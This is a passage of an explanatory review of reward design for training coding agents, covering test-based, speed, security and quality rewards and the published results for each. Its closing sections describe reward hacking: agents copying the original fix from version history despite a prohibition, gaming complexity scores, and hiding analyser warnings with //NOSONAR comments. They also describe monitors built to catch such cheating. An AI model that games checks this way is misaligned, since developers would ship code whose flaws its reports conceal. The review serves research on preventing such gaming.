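The penalty makes training discourage the vulnerable patch and encourage the clean ones more strongly. Without it, training encourages all of them equally.

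The penalty has no effect if all three passing patches share the vulnerability. The rewards are then 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the advantages are again −1.73 and 0.58. This is a serious obstacle for security, because models make some mistakes almost every time. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, only 2.4% of attempts succeeded for server-side request forgery. At that rate, a group of 16 independent attempts would contain a success only about a third of the time.

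### Four ways to combine tests and quality

In the formulas below, *T* is 1 if a patch passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, and *Q* is a quality score from 0 to 1. In the last formula, *c* is 1 for each criterion that a grader considers met, and *w* is the criterion's weight.

| Design | Formula | Reward for a failing patch with perfect quality | Reward for a passing patch with the worst quality | Main weakness |
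|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.6*T* + 0.4*Q* | 0.4 | 0.6 | Rewards code that doesn't work |
| Gate | 1 if *T* = 1 and *Q* = 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | Few attempts earn anything, and one false alarm removes the whole reward |
| Quality among passing patches | *T* × (0.5 + 0.5*Q*) | 0 | 0.5 | Still encourages a bad patch if the other attempts fail |
| Rubric or learned grader | *T* × Σ*wc* ÷ Σ*w* | 0 | 0 | Repeats the grader's mistakes |

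*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses the weighted sum in the table, but replaces *T* with a functional score that allows partial credit and uses a security score based on Bandit's findings as *Q*. A program with half the full functional score and no findings therefore gets 0.7, while one with the full functional score and the worst security score gets 0.6. In the pilot evaluation, Bandit found no problems in any program, so the security term was the same for all of them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which cancels any term that doesn't vary.

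The third design avoids rewarding broken code, but it can still encourage vulnerable code. If three attempts fail and the fourth passes with the worst quality score, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, so the flawed patch has an advantage of 1.73.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers published up to December 2025. Rewards in these papers were commonly fixed weighted sums of several measures. The review warns against sums that let a good score on a secondary measure make up for failed tests, and recommends using tests as a gate or filter wherever they exist. None of the surveyed work used methods that look for the best available trade-offs between competing goals such as correctness, speed and security.

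### What happened when researchers rewarded speed

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these designs on the same tasks. The models wrote programs for competition problems, which come with many human solutions of different speeds. A model's program counted as fast if its speed ranked high enough among the human solutions.

Chambon and colleagues first had to make speed measurable. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, and when the training computers also did the timing, an unchanged program's rank moved by an average of 41 percentage points between runs. They generated larger inputs, timed programs on separate machines and kept 1,302 problems on which human-written solutions differed enough in running time.

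These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on the 302 problems they kept for testing:

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest 50% | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only, including the new ones | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Gate: correct and fast, or nothing | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Two levels of reward among correct programs | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
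| Continuous speed score among correct programs | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Weighted sum | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gate doubled the share of solutions in the fastest 30% and lowered correctness by less than one point. The weighted sum also made programs faster, but it lowered correctness by 11 points because fast programs with wrong answers still received some reward. The model stopped producing correct programs when it was rewarded for speed alone.

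The continuous score worked less well than a simple fast-or-slow judgment. Chambon and colleagues think the coarser reward filters out some timing noise. As expected, the gate also made some attempts useless for training. Early on, every attempt earned the same reward in 40 to 50% of groups with gated rewards, so the model learned nothing from those groups. The researchers partly made up for this with more attempts per problem and larger batches.

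Two larger models also benefited, though correctness fell more in one of them. Qwen 2.5 32B solved 60.0% of the problems when trained only for correctness on the improved tests, 55.7% with the speed gate, and 59.6% when training rewarded speed in steps among correct programs. The gate produced the largest share of solutions that were both correct and in the fastest half, at 39.6%, compared with 36.3% for the stepped reward and 28.7% without a speed reward. The choice between the two speed rewards depends on how much correctness a developer will give up for speed.

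The models learned more than the speed rule used in training. The small model trained with the gate came within one point of the best result on 52 of 60 variations of the speed test. On LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of problems, the larger CWM 32B wrote faster code than its correctness-trained counterpart in up to 83% of comparisons that were not draws.

*RLPF* (2026) also reports that after training for correctness alone, many correct programs were still slower than the baseline. Rewarding speed alone gave too little guidance, because speed only matters once a program works.

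Both experiments used whole programs with clear inputs and outputs. A bug fix in a large project rarely comes with a realistic workload to test it on or a hundred human solutions to rank it against, so a similar reward for patches would need much more preparation.

### Ranking the patches that pass

In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded patch quality while training coding agents at Xiaomi. Their grader is an agent that reads the patches and test results from all the attempts at a task, runs further checks if necessary, and ranks the patches that passed.

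The grader scores each passing patch from 1 to 5 on five criteria: a suitable approach (30% of the total), precision (25%), minimal changes (20%), no unintended side effects (15%) and consistency with the existing code (10%). Most of these criteria concern maintainability, and none specifically covers security or speed. The ranking gives each patch a factor, from 0.2 for major defects to 1 for the best work.

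Dong and colleagues do not simply multiply the rewards by these factors. They also leave out the division by the standard deviation, so in the example with one failing and three passing patches, the advantages start at −0.75 for the failure and 0.25 for each pass. Suppose one passing patch has a factor of 0.5 and the others have 1. There are three ways to apply it:

| What the factor changes | Failing patch | Flawed passing patch | Each clean patch |
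|---|---|---|---|
| The reward | −0.625 | −0.125 | 0.375 |
| The advantage | −0.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| The advantage, scaled back to the original total | −0.75 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The first method discourages a working patch, which may be right if the patch contains a vulnerability but is harsh if it only adds an unneeded helper function. The second discourages the group's attempts more than it encourages them overall. When Dong and colleagues tried the second method, the model's choices became much more random, and its average attempt grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens over 30 training steps.

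They chose the third method, which kept training more stable. But it gives every passing patch a positive advantage, however bad the patch is, so it is better suited to improving style than to preventing vulnerabilities. It also uses only groups that contain both passing and failing patches, so the model learns nothing about quality from tasks it always solves.

After 28 training steps, the model trained with the grader passed 62.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, while the model trained on tests alone passed 50.2%. That gap exaggerates the grader's benefit because the tests-only model's score had fallen rapidly from 58.5% at step 20. The grader-trained model's best score, 63.4%, was about five points higher than that earlier score.

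Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review patches for 30 tasks. It gave an average of 4.03 out of 5 to the model trained with the grader and 3.70 to the model trained without it. Claude was not the grader used in training, but it applied the same five criteria, and the latter model had already deteriorated by the time of the comparison. Training with the grader does seem to have made the patches more like those the grader scored highly. It is unknown whether maintainers would merge more of them or find them easier to change later.

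Other researchers have developed written criteria that could serve the same purpose. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) generates a weighted rubric for each issue and uses it to reward the agent's intermediate steps, but many of the criteria concern finding the right code and not wasting steps. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) found that generated rubrics revealed failures the tests missed. Some of the criteria were redundant or required too specific a solution, and the paper leaves training with the rubrics to future work.

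### Rewarding security with a learned detector

Wu, Du and colleagues trained a model to detect vulnerabilities and used its output as a reward (*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, 2026). They considered static analysers too slow to check thousands of attempts per training step, and many analysers can't scan code that doesn't compile. The detector is given the type of weakness to look for, because each training task is designed to elicit a particular type.

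On four sets of test code, the detector found 81% of the vulnerable examples, but about 41% of the code samples it reported as vulnerable were safe.

The training tasks had no functional tests, so Wu and colleagues rewarded code that was similar in length and structure to what the model had written before the training. The bonus for secure code depended on this similarity, because they feared that the model would otherwise learn to submit empty code, which is always secure.

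They tested three small models on two outside benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average share of secure answers rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, while the functional score fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. A combined measure, which counts secure answers in proportion to how well they work, rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. Two earlier training methods lowered it to about 20%.

The improvement was smaller on CWEval, the benchmark that checks functionality by running tests, where the combined measure rose by only 1.4 points for this model and fell by 0.9 for CodeLlama-7B. The security reward also seems to reduce functionality somewhat. Without it, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 3.4 points higher on functionality and 6.0 points lower on security.

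### AuraForge: producing security tests at scale

Tests that carry out attacks would be a better basis for a reward than an unreliable detector, but few projects have them. Masud and colleagues note that running code often can't show whether it is secure, and that earlier systems for vulnerability work rewarded similarity to a known fix or relied on a learned judge. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to generate the missing tests automatically in *AuraForge*. Some of them also worked on SusVibes, whose tasks have the same form.

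AuraForge starts from past vulnerability fixes and writes the tests in three steps:

1. An agent reads public reports about the vulnerability, without access to the project's code. It describes what an attacker must never be able to achieve, the ways to attempt it, and harmless differences between correct solutions that the tests should ignore.
2. A second agent works inside the vulnerable project and writes tests that carry out these attacks. The tests check whether an attack succeeds, not how the code prevents it. For example, a page may block an unauthorised visitor with an error or send them elsewhere.
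3. A separate program runs the tests on the vulnerable and the fixed version. It keeps them only if both runs finish without errors and at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one.

The result is 679 tasks from 344 projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, covering 177 CWE types. Each task has 8.6 security tests on average. The tasks that came with human-written security tests had an average of 2.9.

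To compare the two kinds of test, Wang and colleagues used 2,450 working solutions by two models:

| | Human-written tests | AuraForge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable solutions rejected | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Secure solutions wrongly rejected | 16.7% | 2.8% |

When the human-written tests wrongly rejected a solution, it was mostly because they required a detail of the original fix. For 18% of the tasks with at least one secure solution, they rejected every secure solution, so training with these tests would have given the model no reward for solving those tasks securely.

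Both rows probably look better than they should. The two sets of tests agreed in 93% of cases, and Wang and colleagues treated those results as correct, so code with a vulnerability that both sets missed would count as secure. The researchers settled most of the disagreements by having a model attack the solution, and checked a sample of those decisions by hand.

Errors in the human-written tests do not greatly change the high rates of insecure code that SusVibes reports. On the Python tasks, the tests wrongly rejected 12.8% of secure solutions and accepted 3.8% of vulnerable ones. When about four fifths of solutions are vulnerable, these errors roughly cancel out.

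### What AuraForge's training achieved

Wang and colleagues used functional and security tests to select training examples. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted the tasks, and they kept 594 attempts that passed both kinds of tests. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, to imitate these attempts. They did not use the tests as a reward in reinforcement learning, which they leave to future work.

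The prompts for 108 of the 594 attempts included a hint about the vulnerability. Wang and colleagues removed the hint before training, so the smaller model learned to write the secure version without it. This helps with mistakes that a model almost always makes without a hint, because ordinary reinforcement learning then has almost no good attempts to reward.

They tested the trained model on the 186 SusVibes tasks and on 82 new JavaScript and TypeScript tasks from projects that were not in the training data:

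| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | SusVibes: works | SusVibes: works and secure | New tasks: works | New tasks: works and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 2.1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Examples selected with human tests | 22.0% | 4.8% | 32.9% | 6.1% |
| Examples selected with AuraForge tests | 28.0% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 8.5% |

Averaged over the two sets, AuraForge raised the share of solutions that worked by 19.7 percentage points and the share that both worked and were secure by 6.2 points. The human tests raised these shares by 14.9 and 4.4 points.

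Most of the gain in secure solutions came from solving more tasks. On SusVibes, about 83% of the working solutions were insecure before training and 79% after. Across both sets, the secure share of working solutions rose from 4 of 34 (12%) to 18 of 82 (22%), a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison also lacks a model trained on working solutions whether or not they were secure, so we can't tell how much the security tests contributed.

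The advantage over human tests is equally uncertain. It amounts to two additional secure solutions on each set, and AuraForge also had more tasks to draw examples from (679 compared with 431). The evidence that AuraForge produces fairer tests is therefore much stronger than the evidence that training with those tests makes a model write more secure code.

### Learning more from the same tests

In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) improved the reward without adding a new kind of check. When every attempt fails, a model learns nothing from a reward of 1 or 0. One alternative is to reward the share of tests passed, but when Xu and colleagues trained a model this way, its performance collapsed. The median SWE-bench task has one test for the fix and 51 for existing behaviour, so a patch that changes nothing would get 51/52, or 98%, of the full reward.

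CodeLift first groups tests that are passed by exactly the same attempts, and attempts that pass exactly the same tests. The weight of a test group is the share of attempt groups that fail it, divided by the sum of these shares for all test groups. Suppose one attempt does nothing, a second fixes the bug but breaks one existing test, and a third passes everything. The test for the fix and the test that the second attempt breaks each have a weight of 0.5, and the other 50 tests, which every attempt passes, have a weight of 0. The three attempts score 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

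CodeLift also scores the code at points where the agent ran its own tests, so useful early steps can earn credit even if the agent later spoils the patch. The model Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 38.3% of SWE-bench Verified with this reward, compared to 34.6% with the usual reward.

CodeLift always gives the same score to two final patches with the same test results, so it can't distinguish the safe contributors page from the dangerous one. It could if its test suite included AuraForge's attacks. These tests would also have large weights, because few attempts would pass them.

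### Giving agents the warnings while they work

Developers can also show an agent an analyser's findings while it works, without changing the model. Meta did this with an internal agent that repairs code after a test fails. Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, compared four versions on 123 real failures:

| Feedback after each edit | Failures repaired on the first run |
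|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Static analysis | 34.1% |
| Test results | 43.9% |
| Both | 42.3% |

Static analysis helped when the agent had no test results, but adding it to test results did not increase the number of repairs. Meta used both in practice, partly because errors during the agent's work fell from 1.0% to 0.2%. The experiment measured only whether the tests passed, so it can't show whether the finished patches had fewer quality problems.

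A separate model then discarded patches that it predicted engineers would reject, and an engineer reviewed the rest. Over three months, engineers reviewed 80% of the proposed fixes and merged 25.5% of the total.

False alarms do less harm when an agent gets feedback as it works than they do in training. The agent can ignore a warning it decides doesn't apply, and a wrong decision affects only one patch, whereas a penalty during training affects everything the model writes later. But feedback has to be available every time an agent works, and it takes extra time and tokens that a trained habit wouldn't need. General requests for better code take less time and fewer tokens than feedback, but their effects have been limited and uneven.

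### What a model might learn instead

A model can increase a quality reward without writing better code. Researchers have observed some of these problems, while others are so far only plausible:

| Problem | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Writing fast programs that give wrong answers | Observed in training by Chambon and colleagues |
| Copying the human fix instead of solving the task | Observed in benchmark runs by Wang and colleagues |
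| Splitting functions to lower a complexity score | Observed by Chapados and colleagues when agents saw the score while working, but not studied in training |
| Submitting empty code to satisfy a vulnerability detector | Only argued |
| Silencing an analyser's warnings | Only argued |
| Avoiding harmless code that causes false alarms | Only argued |

False alarms could do the most damage because they are so common. *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) lists high false-positive rates among the limitations of static analysers. Sajadi and colleagues inspected 60 single-tool findings, and only six were real. A training reward that penalised such findings would penalise harmless code about nine times out of ten.

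In the example with four attempts, suppose the analyser misses the vulnerable patch and raises a false alarm about one of the clean ones. The wrongly flagged patch then has an advantage of −0.30 and the vulnerable one 0.90. Random mistakes would mostly slow training down, but analysers tend to make the same mistake about the same kind of code, so a model could learn to avoid that code. For example, if moving a function makes old warnings look new, the model might learn never to reorganise a file.

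Silencing a warning can be easier than avoiding it. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) explains that in Java, the comment `//NOSONAR` hides all of SonarQube's warnings on a line, and an annotation can hide a type of warning throughout a class. The system uses both on warnings it has classified as false alarms. Training that rewards a model for producing fewer warnings would also reward it for hiding real problems this way. Developers could prevent this by removing the comments and annotations before the scan, but the model could still rewrite the code so that the flaw remains in a form the analyser doesn't recognise.

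Splitting functions is harder to judge because it often makes code tidier but hardly affected the agents' later success in the experiment by Chapados and colleagues. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) measured how well agents could build on earlier code and found that complexity and verbosity did not fully explain the differences, which often came from subtler effects on how the program behaved. A reward for low complexity could therefore reduce complexity and still leave much of the maintenance problem unsolved.

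Most existing safeguards deal with cheating on tests. Wang and colleagues found that agents had obtained the original solution in 16% of 5,174 runs on SusVibes, mostly from the project's version history, although the prompt prohibited this. They therefore removed the history and leftover copies of the solution from AuraForge's tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that agents kept looking for shortcuts even after such repairs, so it adds a monitor that corrects the reward when a success seems to depend on a shortcut.

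The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running the tests in a separate environment and having a model inspect every passing submission for cheating. Submissions caught cheating receive no reward. The model could also check for vulnerabilities, though it would then have the same weaknesses as any other learned grader. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) argues that earlier collections of such cheating focus too much on unit tests, so there has been little material for testing whether a monitor would notice other kinds of cheating.

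### Checks that play no part in training

The best safeguard is to evaluate the model with checks that never affected its reward. Suppose training penalises Semgrep findings, and the share of patches with a finding falls from 20% to 5%. If the share of patches that real attacks can exploit stays at 10%, the model has learned to satisfy Semgrep. If the exploitable share falls too, the training has probably made the code safer.

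The checks used for training and evaluation need to differ in kind as well as in their examples. Chambon and colleagues tested their models on new problems and many speed rules, which is good evidence that the models learned to write faster programs of that type. Wu and colleagues used outside security benchmarks, and the gains were smaller on the one that runs functional tests. Dong and colleagues used a different model to judge quality but gave it the same criteria as in training, so their evaluation couldn't detect a fault in the criteria.

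Masud and colleagues recommend that researchers report how closely a reward agrees with a more trustworthy measure, check whether that agreement weakens during training, and remove each part of the reward in turn to see what it contributes. For maintainability, one such measure might be how quickly other developers can make the next change. Measuring this is too slow and expensive to use as a reward, but researchers could do it on a small sample at the end of training.

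Held-out checks lose their value if developers use them too often. A company that trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best held-out score has, in effect, trained on that score. To know whether the improvement was real, it would need another set of checks that it left unused until the end.
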